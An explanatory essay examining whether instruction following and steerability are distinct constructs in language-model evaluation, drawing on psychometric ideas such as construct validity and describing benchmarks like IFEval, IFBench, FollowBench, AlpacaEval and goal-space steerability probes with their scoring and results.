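# Whether instruction following and steerability are distinct constructs in model evaluation

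## What the question means and what is needed to answer it

Developers and researchers use the labels "instruction following" and "steerability" for tests of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Instruction following means doing what an explicit instruction says, such as writing three paragraphs when the user asks for three. Steerability means how far a user can move a model's behaviour toward a chosen target, such as a certain tone or reading level. Many people use the terms interchangeably, so they may take a high score under one label as evidence about the other. That inference is safe only if both labels name the same ability.

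Llama 3.3 70B, which Meta released in December 2024, seems to do well at instruction following but less well at steerability. It scored 92.1 out of 100 on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum length or a word that the answer must contain, according to the Meta model card that NVIDIA's *llama-3.3-70b-instruct* page reproduces. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) asked the same model to rewrite texts to change how hard they were to read, and made no request about formality. When the texts became harder to read, they also became more formal. The measures in this experiment allow a text to become harder without becoming more formal, because difficulty depends on sentence length and syllables per word, while formality depends on the mix of parts of speech.

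The two tests may measure the same ability, with the second test being harder. They may instead measure two abilities, obeying an instruction and leaving everything else alone, and the model may be better at the first. Or the difference may come from the scoring. For example, a rewrite that is harder to read but too formal passes a check for "harder to read" but loses marks under a rule that also considers formality. Results from a single model are consistent with all three explanations.

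### Constructs, benchmarks and labels

In psychology, a construct is an attribute that a test is meant to measure but that nobody can observe directly, such as shyness or mathematical ability. A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring a model's answers. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) uses the benchmark GSM8K as an example. Its construct is multi-step mathematical reasoning, its tasks are grade-school word problems, and its rule gives credit only for an exact match with the right answer. A model's GSM8K score shows how well it answered those problems under that rule. Concluding that the model reasons well requires an inference from the score, and construct validity is the degree to which the score supports that inference.

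IFEval and the rewriting test are benchmarks, while instruction following and steerability are constructs. A benchmark's label is separate from both, and a developer can change it at will. Meta's table of results lists IFEval under "Steerability", while Chang and colleagues class it as instruction following. They built their own test partly because a single pass-or-fail score can hide side effects, which are changes the user did not ask for.

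Meta's choice fits its own definition. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) defines steerability as the ability to direct a model's actions and outcomes to meet developer and user specifications, and Meta's annotators judged it by how consistently a model followed the instructions in a system prompt (standing instructions that a developer places before the conversation). OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) similarly explains "steerable" as able to follow very detailed instructions accurately. *Steer Model beyond Assistant* (2026) defines steerability slightly more widely, as the capacity to adhere to a broad range of user-specified goals. *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable* (2025) uses a very different kind of test, in which people got five attempts to prompt a model into producing a particular headline, and their prompts could not use the headline's own words.

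In psychology, the jingle fallacy is the belief that two different things are the same because they share a name. Lawson and Robins (2021), in *Sibling Constructs*, trace it to Edward Thorndike, who complained in 1904 of an "unthinking acceptance of verbal equality as proof of real equality". Their example is executive function, which psychologists long treated as one coherent ability. Its tests turned out to measure several loosely related processes, including working memory and inhibitory control, and treating these as one ability led to years of inconsistent findings.

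The jangle fallacy is the reverse, the belief that one thing is two because it has two names. Truman Kelley described it in 1927, and according to Wikipedia his example was "achievement" and "intelligence". Grit, which its proponents define as perseverance and passion for long-term goals, may be a recent example. Lawson and Robins cite a correlation of .77 between questionnaires for grit and for the much older trait of conscientiousness, and critics think that both measure the same trait.

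Researchers could be making both errors at once when they evaluate language models. If IFEval and the headline task have little in common, grouping both under "steerability" is a jingle. If Meta uses "steerability" to mean what others call instruction following, treating the two words as two abilities is a jangle. Lawson and Robins add that people make these errors about both constructs and measures, and often don't make clear which they mean. The distinction matters here because a badly designed steerability benchmark might measure only instruction following even if steerability is a separate ability.

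### Correlation across models

Scores can help settle the matter, but only if they come from many models. A correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 (one rises as the other falls) through 0 (no straight-line relation) to 1 (perfect agreement). Benchmark researchers correlate two benchmarks across models, as psychologists correlate two tests across people, so each model is one data point. The model card for Llama 3.3 has four such data points. In the table below, MATH consists of competition problems, and MMLU Pro consists of hard multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects.

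| Model | IFEval (rank) | MATH (rank) | MMLU Pro (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.4 (4) | 51.9 (4) | 48.3 (4) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 87.5 (3) | 68.0 (3) | 66.4 (3) |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 88.6 (2) | 73.8 (2) | 73.3 (1) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1 (1) | 77.0 (1) | 68.9 (2) |

The ordinary correlation between the IFEval and MATH columns is 0.98. A rank correlation compares only the order of the models, not the size of the gaps between them. The usual version, Spearman's, equals 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) for n models without ties, where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. IFEval and MATH put the four models in the same order, so every d is 0 and the rank correlation is 1. Between IFEval and MMLU Pro the top two models swap places, so Σd² is 2 and the rank correlation is 1 − 12/60, or 0.8. Ranks suit benchmarks because a one-point difference near the top of one scale may not mean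 the same as a one-point difference in the middle of another. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) uses ranks to compare 56 benchmarks across 53 models.

Four models from one developer are far too few to prove anything, since two unrelated tests would rank four models in the same order one time in 24. The example still shows the main difficulty. The rank correlation is perfect, even though nobody thinks that solving competition problems and keeping to a word limit are the same ability.

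A likely reason is that models differ in size and training, which affect nearly everything a model does. Training usually has three stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection, about 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) for Llama 3.3. Instruction tuning then trains the model on instructions paired with good responses. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a scoring system rewards some more than others, and training makes the rewarded kind more likely. When the rewards derive from human preferences, this is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A developer who improves this training will probably produce a model that is better at mathematics and at following instructions, and perhaps easier to steer.

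Bean and colleagues point out that most benchmark tasks include instructions, which is another source of correlation. Of the 445 benchmarks in their review, 21.1% require a specific output format, and a model that mishandles the format can lose marks for a problem it solved correctly. Some scores for other abilities therefore partly reflect instruction following, as will any steerability score if the user steers by typing a request.

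### Convergent and discriminant validity

A high correlation between an instruction-following benchmark and a steerability benchmark is thus hard to interpret without something to compare it with. Campbell and Fiske (1959) supplied that comparison in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*. Convergent validity is evidence that different measures of the same construct agree, and discriminant validity is evidence that measures of different constructs agree less. Trochim, in *The Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, imagines a study in which a questionnaire, a teacher and a parent each rate schoolchildren's self-esteem. The three ratings should agree fairly well, and the questionnaire should agree better with the teacher's rating of self-esteem than with the teacher's rating of a different trait, such as how readily the child confides in others.

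Psychologists already discarded tests that correlated too little with other measures of the same thing. Campbell and Fiske stressed that a test can also fail by correlating too much with a measure of something supposedly different. Their classic example is a social intelligence test that Robert Thorndike examined in 1936. Three of its subtests, on memory, comprehension and vocabulary, correlated with one another at only .23 to .31. Their correlations with the matching subtests of an ordinary mental alertness test were .31, .48 and .47. Each subtest correlated more strongly with a part of the mental alertness test than with the other two social intelligence subtests, so the scores gave no grounds for treating social intelligence as a separate ability.

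Trochim's textbook sets a stricter standard, that measures of different constructs should not correlate highly at all. This standard suits language models poorly, because even their scores on mathematics and on keeping to word limits can correlate. The comparative standard, which Desai and colleagues adopt, is more useful. It requires at least two benchmarks under each label and scores from the same models on all of them. For steerability to count as distinct, scores on the steerability benchmarks would have to correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on the instruction-following benchmarks.

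Even this comparison can mislead. If every instruction-following benchmark used pass-or-fail checks and every steerability benchmark measured distance from a target, the benchmarks might fall into two groups because researchers scored them differently, regardless of the models' abilities. Score differences that come from how a test works, and not from the trait, are called method variance. Campbell and Fiske's remedy was to measure every trait by every method and put the correlations in a table, the multitrait-multimethod matrix. No published study appears to have done this for instruction following and steerability on one set of models, so most of the evidence on the question is indirect.

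### Four possible answers

Stating the possible answers exactly requires the idea of a latent factor, an unobserved variable that a statistician infers from the correlations among scores. If six benchmarks all correlate about equally, a single factor can account for the correlations. If they form two groups of three, with high correlations within each group and low ones between the groups, two factors describe them better. A factor loading is the strength of the link between a factor and one benchmark's score.

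If a benchmark labelled instruction following and one labelled steerability each measure their own factor, and the two share nothing else, such as a scoring method, then the expected correlation between their scores is the product of the two loadings and the correlation between the factors. With loadings of 0.8 and 0.9, the scores should correlate at 0.72 if the factors are identical (a correlation of 1), and at 0.36 if the factors correlate at 0.5. Two imperfect tests of one construct will therefore correlate at less than 1, so a correlation of about 0.7 does not prove that there are two abilities.

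Lawson and Robins treat the sameness of two constructs as a matter of degree and advise against forcing every pair into "same" or "different". The four answers that follow are best read as points on a range.

**The labels name the same construct.** If so, the correlation between the factors is 1. A steerability benchmark should correlate with an instruction-following benchmark about as well as it does with another equally reliable steerability benchmark, and one factor should account for the correlations among all of them. Training that improves scores on one kind of benchmark should improve scores on the other, except for gains that come from learning the quirks of a particular test. Llama 3.3's drift into formality would mean only that the rewriting task is harder than IFEval.

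Steerability may include instruction following, since a user who steers with words needs a model that obeys the request, gets the amount right and leaves the rest alone. It can also be argued that instruction following includes steerability, because "make this more formal" is an instruction like any other. If steerability is the broader ability, some models should follow instructions well but respond poorly to steering, as Llama 3.3 appears to, and few or none should do the reverse. However, an easy test and a hard test of a single ability would produce the same pattern. Evaluators can distinguish these explanations by subtracting whatever the instruction-following factor predicts from the steerability scores and checking whether the steerability benchmarks still agree with one another. If there is only one ability, nothing systematic should remain.

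Instruction following and steerability may be distinct constructs that overlap. Both may depend on understanding what the user wants, while instruction following also requires keeping track of many separate demands, and steerability requires fine control over style. If so, scores on tests of one construct should correlate well above zero with scores on tests of the other, but less strongly than scores on tests of the same construct correlate with each other. Two correlated factors should also fit the scores better than one. Some models should follow explicit instructions well but steer poorly, and others should steer well but miss explicit instructions.

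If instruction following and steerability are separate constructs, then among models of equal general ability, the instruction-following score would not help predict the steerability score. Training aimed at one should leave the other roughly unchanged. The raw scores could still correlate, because model size and training can raise both.

Training experiments provide more direct evidence about all four answers than correlations do, because the experimenter changes one ability and measures the effect on the other. Lawson and Robins include this test among their ten criteria for comparing constructs. The result is easier to interpret when only one score changes. If both scores rise, the two abilities may be one, or the training may have improved a third ability that both tests require, such as careful reading of the prompt.

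## How instruction following is measured

People can easily check whether an answer has the requested number of paragraphs, but they may disagree about whether its tone is funny. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, which avoids such disagreements by including only instructions that a program can check. IFEval became the most popular test of instruction following.

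### How IFEval works

IFEval has 541 prompts, each of which combines an ordinary task, such as writing an essay, with one or more of 25 types of instruction. The types include a minimum or maximum number of words, an exact number of bullet points, words that must or must not appear, a language for the whole answer and a ban on commas. Zhou and colleagues used a language model to remove prompts with conflicting instructions and to reword the rest for variety, then checked and edited every prompt by hand.

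Under strict scoring, the program checks the answer exactly as the model wrote it. This fails some answers that a reader would accept. For instance, a model told to end an email with a certain sentence may put that sentence in bold, and the asterisks that mark bold text prevent a match. Loose scoring therefore checks eight versions of the answer: the original, one without asterisks, one without the first line, one without the last line, and every combination of these changes. An instruction counts as followed if any version passes.

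Suppose a user asks for an email to a landlord about a broken heater. The email must have at least 50 words, contain no commas, and end with the exact phrase "Thank you for your help." The model writes "Sure, here is your email:" on its own line, then a 60-word email with no commas and the closing phrase in bold.

| | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|
| At least 50 words | Followed | Followed |
| No commas | Not followed, because of the comma after "Sure" | Followed, without the first line |
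| Exact closing phrase | Not followed, because of the asterisks | Followed, without the asterisks |
| Instruction-level score | 1/3 | 3/3 |
| Prompt-level score | 0 | 1 |

The instruction-level score is the share of all instructions in the benchmark that the model followed, and the prompt-level score is the share of prompts in which it followed every instruction. If prompt i has mᵢ instructions, and sᵢⱼ is 1 when the model follows instruction j and 0 otherwise, the instruction-level score is Σsᵢⱼ / Σmᵢ. The prompt-level score averages the product of each prompt's sᵢⱼ over all prompts, so a single failure reduces a prompt's contribution to zero. If the email had one comma in the middle, the loose scores above would drop to 2/3 at the instruction level and 0 at the prompt level.

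A model's result depends on which score is used. In 2023 GPT-4 scored 76.9% on the strict prompt-level measure and 85.4% on the loose instruction-level measure. Loose scoring can be too generous, since an answer that exceeds a word limit may pass once the program removes its first line. Some developers change the scoring rules. *Jais 2* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred models, describes a version that gives zero to any answer that is incoherent, very repetitive or in the wrong language, however many explicit instructions it satisfies.

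The original rules have no such safeguard, and they do not test whether the answer is true. One example from Zhou and colleagues is a question about who built the first artificial ice rink, with a limit of 487 words. The answer names John Gamgee, London and 1876, but it passes because it is within the word limit, and it would have passed with any other name.

### What high and low scores mean

A low IFEval score is hard to interpret. Zhou and Shbita (2026), in *Evaluating Ill-Defined Tasks in Large Language Models*, cite a score of 19.72 for GPT-2, a 2019 model that OpenAI never trained to follow instructions. They also scored a dummy model that gave the same meaningless output, such as "AAA", to every prompt, and it got 17.55. An answer like "AAA" satisfies instructions to avoid commas, stay under a maximum length or write in capitals. Zhou and Shbita conclude that IFEval can overestimate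 a model's ability to follow instructions. This is a good reason to distrust scores near 20, but a score of 90 is still informative, just as a high score on a four-option multiple-choice exam is informative even though guessing gets about a quarter of the answers right.

A different problem with high scores is that many models now have them. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a strict prompt-level score of 95.9% for OpenAI's GPT-5, measured after correcting flawed or ambiguous prompts in the original benchmark. On the uncorrected version, some of the last few points may depend on errors in the prompts rather than on the models. IFEval can still separate small or partly trained models, and researchers use it for that, but it is little help in determining which of the best models follows instructions better.

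Dong and colleagues wrote nine variants of each IFEval prompt and found that scores dropped by up to 61.8%. Zhou and Shbita attribute this drop to rewording, but only three of the variants were rewordings. Three others added an instruction that the program did not score, and three changed a detail of the instruction or the task, such as "at least 400 words" to "around 450 words". A model got credit for a prompt only if it passed the original and all nine variants. For three of the models, the table shows the percentage of prompts the model got credit for, and the percentage on which it passed the original plus the three variants of a given kind.

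| Model | Original only | With rewordings | With extra instructions | With changed details | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9 | 90.4 | 86.5 | 88.7 | 78.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1 | 88.9 | 80.0 | 80.6 | 71.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.0 | 41.4 | 33.3 | 34.2 | 22.2 |

The 61.8% is the relative drop from 58.0 to 22.2 for Qwen3-0.6B, a tiny model with the largest drop among the 46 that Dong and colleagues tested. Rewording alone lowered that model's score by about 17 points and Llama 3.3's by only about 3. Part of the drop also comes from requiring a model to pass all ten variants. If GPT-5 had an independent 95.9% chance of passing each variant, it would pass all ten only 66% of the time, which is below its actual score of 78.4%.

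The experiment still shows that a single IFEval score does not capture differences in consistency. Gemma 3 27B ranked 17th among the open models on the original prompts and 7th when it had to pass all ten versions of each prompt. In a separate test of Qwen3-8B, changing a word limit from 600 to 610 turned many passes into failures.

### Other tests with the same label

Developers can train models on IFEval's 25 types of instruction, so a high score may reflect practice on those types rather than a general ability. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduces IFBench to test this. Its 300 prompts combine real user requests that had never been public with 58 new types of instruction, such as writing two statements for every question or using a French word at regular intervals. A program does the scoring, so again the score doesn't measure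 whether an answer is good or true.

GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on IFBench in mid-2025, which Pyatkin and colleagues took as evidence that most models overfit to IFEval. IFBench's instructions may also be harder than IFEval's, since many require careful counting. Those two models are now well behind the frontier, so their scores don't show that IFBench is still difficult for the best models. It remains difficult for small models from 2024. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of 26.5% for Qwen2.5-7B and 22.5% for Llama 3.1 8B, and the paper's training method raised Llama's score to 36.4%.

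*FollowBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) includes instructions that no short program can check. Its 820 instructions were built by starting from simple requests and adding one constraint at a time, up to five. For example, a request for five films becomes a request for five Chinese films, and then for five Chinese films from before 1990. The constraints include background facts that the answer should take into account, such as a small child at home, and patterns that the model must pick up from examples. A program scores tasks with a definite answer, and GPT-4 judges the rest. In a sample of 100 cases, GPT-4's verdicts matched those of human experts 88% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 85% of the time.

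GPT-4 was also the best of the 13 models tested in that 2023 study. Starting from one constraint, it passed an average of 3.3 consecutive levels. But some of the tasks are math word problems or programming, so a model may fail because it reasons badly rather than because it ignored an instruction. A pass shows that the answer met the listed constraints, but not that it was otherwise accurate or useful.

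*InFoBench* (Qin, Song and colleagues, 2024) splits 500 instructions into 2,250 yes-or-no questions. One instruction is to write ten one-sentence hotel reviews, half of them positive, and then a two-sentence summary. It becomes eight questions, including whether there are exactly ten reviews and whether the summary captures their main points. GPT-4 answers the questions, and the score is the share of "yes" answers, the same formula as IFEval's instruction-level score. A version of GPT-4 scored highest in early 2024, at 89.4%. All six models did best on content and style and worst on numbers and rules about language, so the mix of constraints in a test can affect how capable a model looks. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that InFoBench does not measure whether answers are truthful or harmless.

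AlpacaEval treats any user request as an instruction. According to *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi et al., 2024), GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answer to each of 805 requests with a baseline's answer and gives the probability that the model's is better. The model's win rate is the average of these probabilities. AlpacaEval has no list of each request's requirements, so a model that ignored a word limit could still win with a more appealing answer.

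The judge also favoured long answers. The baseline model scores 50% against itself by definition, but it scored 22.9% when Dubois and colleagues told it to be concise and 64.3% when they told it to give as much detail as possible. They then fitted a regression that predicts the judge's choice from the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the request, and set the difference in length to zero. This narrowed the range to between 41.9% and 51.6%. The corrected scores rank models much as human voters do on the website Chatbot Arena (rank correlation 0.98). Length still has some effect. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), one model's corrected score ranged from 23% to 29% when only the requested length changed.

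Newer tests include more requirements about content. *LIFT* (2026) describes two from this year, AdvancedIF and ComplexConstraints, in which experts write the criteria for each prompt. Each ComplexConstraints prompt has 10 to 40 criteria, while each IFBench prompt has at most two constraints.

### Whether the tests agree

In *Chasing Random*, a study of how to select training data, Diddee and Ippolito (2024) compared IFEval with AlpacaEval. They trained many copies of LLaMA-7B on different selections from four collections of instructions and answers. The copies' scores on the two benchmarks had little or no correlation. Among copies trained on the largest selections, those that did better on IFEval tended, if anything, to do worse on AlpacaEval.

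A comparison of ordinary models would probably find a higher correlation. These copies all had the same size and pretraining, and differences in those usually raise or lower most benchmark scores together. The copies may also have been too similar to distinguish with these tests, since no data selection method consistently beat random selection. When real differences are small, random error accounts for more of the variation in scores and pulls the correlation toward zero. The study therefore shows that better training data for one benchmark need not be better for the other, but not that the two are unrelated in general.

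Random error is a less likely explanation for what Pyatkin and colleagues found. They trained Tülu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model, with reinforcement learning that rewarded it only for satisfying constraints a program can check. Its IFEval score rose from 81.1 to 92.2 and its IFBench score from 25.5 to 44.6, but its AlpacaEval score fell from 33.5 to 21.3. In one example of this kind of training going too far, a model answered a question about a flower shop's profits by repeating, in bold, the five words it had to include. When Pyatkin and colleagues added a reward for general quality, the AlpacaEval score recovered to 31.6, but the IFBench score reached only 30.

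FollowBench and AlpacaEval also rank some models differently. Jiang and colleagues list both scores for six models, using the 2023 version of AlpacaEval, and the rank correlation between them is about 0.55. WizardLM 13B beat GPT-3.5 on AlpacaEval, 89.2 to 86.3, but reached only 2.2 levels on FollowBench, compared with 2.9 for GPT-3.5. Six models are too few for a firm estimate, and AlpacaEval did not correct for length at the time.

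Even tests of explicit constraints can give different results for the same training method. Li and colleagues compared several methods on IFEval, IFBench and FollowBench. Their own method raised Qwen2.5-7B's scores by 19.5, 5.5 and 4.5 points respectively. The IFEval gain may be so much larger because the training data was based on IFEval and included some of its prompts, though not those used for testing. Another method, SPAR, which trains a model on corrected versions of its failed answers, raised the same model's score by 1 point on IFEval and 7 on IFBench but lowered it by 21 on FollowBench. The IFEval figures are rough because they come from only 108 prompts, but a drop of 21 points over FollowBench's 820 instructions is too large to be chance.

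Some of the disagreement may come from how the tests are scored, since a program scores IFEval and IFBench while a language model scores AlpacaEval and much of FollowBench. Other results suggest a shared ability. *LIFT* reports that rewarding models for meeting the experts' criteria in AdvancedIF and ComplexConstraints also improves their scores on instruction-following tests not used in training. Pyatkin and colleagues likewise improved IFBench scores without training on any of its 58 constraint types.

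### Whether instruction following is one construct

Benchmark designers probably use "instruction following" for at least two constructs. One is compliance with explicit constraints, which IFEval and IFBench measure most directly. The other is the general quality of an answer to a request, which AlpacaEval measures through a judge's preferences. Pyatkin and colleagues raised compliance but lowered general quality. FollowBench and InFoBench are closer to measuring compliance, though some of their requirements depend on judgement or reasoning. It is less clear whether compliance is a single ability. Training on some constraints improves compliance with others, which suggests a shared ability, but the gains are uneven.

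Supporters of narrow tests can reply that a broad test is no use if its scores are unreliable. IFEval is scored by a program, which gives the same answer the same score every time. Zhou and Shbita report that scores on ComplexBench, a benchmark that relies partly on a model judge, varied by up to 2% when the same judge rescored the same answers. Because judges can make errors, *MCJudgeBench* (2026) tests them by comparing their verdicts on each constraint with labels of "yes", "partial" or "no".

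Human experts have a similar problem. Qin and colleagues asked three of them to score models' answers to 50 instructions, first with an overall rating from 1 to 5 and then with InFoBench's yes-or-no questions. They measured agreement about which model's answer was better with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree perfectly. Kappa was 0.28 for the ratings and 0.53 for the questions, so the specific questions made the scores more reliable. Many of these questions were about content or style, which a simple program cannot check, so a test can become more reliable without being as narrow as IFEval.

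The reply justifies using IFEval for what it measures, but not treating its score as a measure of everything people call instruction following. For example, if a steerability benchmark correlated poorly with IFEval, that would suggest steerability differs from compliance with checkable constraints. Steerability might still overlap heavily with what InFoBench or AlpacaEval measures.

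## How steerability is defined and measured

Researchers agree even less about steerability than about instruction following. Some measure how far a rewritten text differs from what the user asked for. Others measure whether people can get a model to produce something they have in mind, whether the model will take on a persona or a community's views, or how it responds when a researcher alters its internal state.

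### Distance from a goal

Chang and colleagues define steerability as how close a model's output comes to the user's goal on several attributes of a text at once. They asked models to rewrite texts and measured four attributes with fixed formulas.

| Attribute | Formula | Value at 0 | Value at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading difficulty (US school grade) | 0.39 × words per sentence + 11.8 × syllables per word − 15.59 | 2.8 | 12.9 |
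| Formality | Half of: 100 + % nouns, adjectives, prepositions and articles − % pronouns, verbs, adverbs and interjections | 40.4 | 69.1 |
| Variety of vocabulary | Average length of a stretch of text before repeated words become too common | 44.8 | 128.5 |
| Length | Number of words | 78 | 1,509 |

On each attribute, 0 and 1 mark the ends of the middle 95% of 8,303 texts from news sites, Reddit, novels and television recaps. Anything beyond an end counts as 0 or 1. Every text is then a point in a four-dimensional space, the goal-space. If z₀ is the source text, z* the user's goal and ẑ the model's output, three measures describe how the output misses the goal:

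- Steering error is the straight-line distance between goal and output, ‖z* − ẑ‖.
- Miscalibration is the part of the miss that lies along the requested direction, divided by the size of the requested change, ‖z* − z₀‖. It is high when a model changes the right thing by too much or too little.
- Orthogonality is the part of the miss at right angles to the requested direction, divided by the size of the change the model actually made, ‖ẑ − z₀‖. It runs from 0, when there are no side effects, to 1, when there is nothing else.

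To calculate the two parts of z* − ẑ, let u be the unit vector pointing from z₀ to z*. The part along the requested direction has length |(z* − ẑ)·u|, and by Pythagoras' theorem the perpendicular part has length √(‖z* − ẑ‖² − ((z* − ẑ)·u)²).

In an example with only two dimensions, reading difficulty and formality, the source text is at (0.3, 0.5), which means a grade level of about 5.8 and a formality score of about 55. The user wants a harder text that is no more formal, so the goal is (0.7, 0.5), or roughly grade 9.9. The model's rewrite is at (0.6, 0.8), which is grade 8.9 with a formality score of 63. It misses the goal by 0.1 in difficulty and 0.3 in formality, but would pass a check that tested only whether the text became harder to read. The steering error is √(0.1² + 0.3²), or 0.32. Miscalibration is 0.1/0.4, or 0.25, because the model made three quarters of the requested change.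 Orthogonality is 0.3/√(0.3² + 0.3²), or 0.71.

Orthogonality can be misleading on its own. If the model had returned the source unchanged, it would have caused no side effects, but its steering error would have been 0.4, worse than that of the flawed rewrite. In a simpler test with two attributes, Llama 3.1 8B did copy the source text in 135 of 1,024 cases.

The main test, which Chang and colleagues call a steerability probe, pairs each of 64 source texts with 32 goals, making 2,048 requests. Each goal is to raise or lower three randomly chosen attributes by 0.1 to 0.7 and leave the fourth unchanged. Sampling goals evenly gives unusual requests, such as "more formal but shorter", as much weight as common ones. A template turns each goal into a prompt, using "slightly" for changes below 0.2, "much" for changes above 0.5 and no adverb for those in between. Each prompt also includes an instruction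 to change nothing else, even if the result sounds unnatural.

Since the prompt distinguishes only three sizes of change, the scoring sorts requested and actual changes into the same three sizes. In the example above, the shortfall in difficulty would no longer count against the model, because 0.3 and 0.4 are both medium changes, but the rise in formality still would.

Llama 3.3 70B had a median steering error of 0.452, compared with 0.770 for choosing levels at random. GPT-4.1 did slightly better, at 0.429. Llama 3.3's median orthogonality was 0.718, almost the same as in the example. Larger models came closer to the requested amount of change, with median miscalibration falling from 0.667 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.455 for the 70B version. Side effects hardly decreased with size. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

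Llama 3.3 also did worse on requests that ran against the usual correlation between difficulty and formality. Its median steering error was 0.404 when the prompt asked for both to rise or both to fall, and 0.535 when it asked for one to rise and the other to fall. The GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen models showed the same pattern. The models seem to have trouble separating attributes that usually go together. A failure to understand "harder to read" or "less formal" is an unlikely explanation, since the same phrases appear in both kinds of request.

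The formulas may not capture what users mean. Someone who asks for a harder text may be happy to get a more formal one, and readers may not see a shift in the mix of nouns and pronouns as a change in formality. Chang and colleagues checked the formulas by having Llama 3.1 8B compare each source with its rewrite. Its judgments matched the formulas 84% of the time on length, 73% on both difficulty and formality, and 67% on variety of vocabulary. This is better than chance, but a small model is a weak stand-in for human readers. Some of the measured side effects may be too slight for any user to notice.

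### Reaching an output the model can produce

*What's Producible May Not Be Reachable* starts from the fact that a user can be disappointed for two reasons. The model may be incapable of producing what the user wants, or it may be capable but the user can't get it to. Suppose r measures how much the user likes an output. Then the gap between the best conceivable output and the one the user ends up with has two parts:

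r(best conceivable) − r(obtained) = [r(best conceivable) − r(best producible)] + [r(best producible) − r(obtained)]

The first bracket is the producibility gap and the second is the steerability gap. To isolate the steerability gap, the study asks people to make a model reproduce something it has already produced. Because the model is capable of producing this target, any remaining distance between the target and what people get is a failure of steering.

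In the larger part of the study, 277 people tried to recreate 554 images using ten image generators. Other people judged the attempts unsatisfactory 60% of the time. The fifth attempt was closer to the target than the first only 62% of the time, where 50% would mean no improvement. The researchers also had a language model rewrite each person's first prompt without seeing the target or any of the results. With the same number of tries, these rewrites achieved 52% of the improvement that people did. Much of people's improvement therefore probably came from having more tries rather than from learning to steer.

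The headline task covers five language models and is smaller, with 62 people and 118 headlines. Raters were very satisfied with 17% of the results, and people's last attempts were not reliably better than their first.

A poor score on this kind of test doesn't necessarily mean that a model ignored its instructions, because people may describe their target badly. The study has some evidence that the image models also contributed to poor scores. In 54% of first attempts, raters thought the prompt described the target better than it described the resulting image. The headline task has no such check, and people weren't allowed to use the target's own words, a handicap ordinary users don't have.

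The definition also allows the reverse, perfect steerability with no instruction following. A model that can produce only one output ignores everything the user types, but it has no steerability gap because every user can reach that output. *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable* acknowledges this and recommends measuring producibility as well. Restricting one image generator to fewer random seeds made it easier to steer but narrowed the range of images it could produce.

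People can steer a model without giving it instructions. In a follow-up with 500 participants, some refined an image by rewriting their prompt, while others chose repeatedly between variations that the system suggested. Picking from well-chosen suggestions improved the images more than twice as much as rewriting the prompt.

Chang and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B produce four rewrites for each request and kept the one with the lowest steering error. The median error was 0.404, lower than GPT-4.1's with a single attempt, so the small model could often produce a better answer than the one it usually gave.

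### Taking on a persona or a community's views

A third group of researchers wants models that can represent people with different values, and so measures steerability by how well a model can take on someone else's outlook. In *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*, Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024) put statements such as "It's important to do a thorough job in your work" into the system prompt as principles, then asked the model whether it would say other statements about the same trait. Their test covers 32 traits, from conscientiousness to political views, and steers the model towards and away from each one.

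Their steerability index compares the steered answers with the model's normal ones. For steering towards a trait, it is

γ = (D₀ − Dₖ) / D

where D₀ is the distance between the model's normal answers and those of a perfect example of the trait, Dₖ is the same distance after k steering statements, and D is the distance between the two extremes of the trait. The distances are between probability distributions, but the index is roughly the change in the share of answers that fit the trait. If a model gives agreeable answers 60% of the time normally and 80% after steering, its index is about 0.2.

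This index measures how much a model's behaviour changes, whereas an instruction-following test scores only the final answer. A model that is already agreeable 95% of the time can score at most about 0.05 for steering towards agreeableness, even if it then answers every question perfectly and would get full marks on IFEval.

Miehling and colleagues tested six small models from Meta, IBM and Microsoft. A single statement moved Llama 3 8B by an average of 0.22 towards a trait and 0.56 away from it, while IBM's Granite 7B moved by only 0.05 and 0.16. Extra statements usually increased the shift. Miehling and colleagues conclude that models resist moving away from their default personas. The yes-or-no format limits how far these results apply to ordinary conversation, although Llama 3 8B's free-form answers to a few questions on agreeableness changed in the expected way.

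Other persona tests do not account for the starting point. *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation* (2024) defines steerability as the percentage of a model's statements that support the stance its persona should hold, as judged by GPT-4. Miehling and colleagues report that the study found models harder to steer towards personas with statistically unlikely combinations of traits. The rewriting test showed something similar when a request went against the usual link between difficulty and formality.

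*STEER-BENCH* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model can adopt the views of an online community. It uses 30 pairs of contrasting Reddit forums, such as r/Parenting and r/Childfree, across 19 subject areas. For each topic that both forums in a pair discuss, GPT-4o read comments from each and wrote questions that the two communities would answer differently, along with the answer each would give. The benchmark has 5,552 multiple-choice questions. In the main version, the model sees 12 sample questions on a topic with one community's answers, then has to pick that community's answer to a new question on the same topic.

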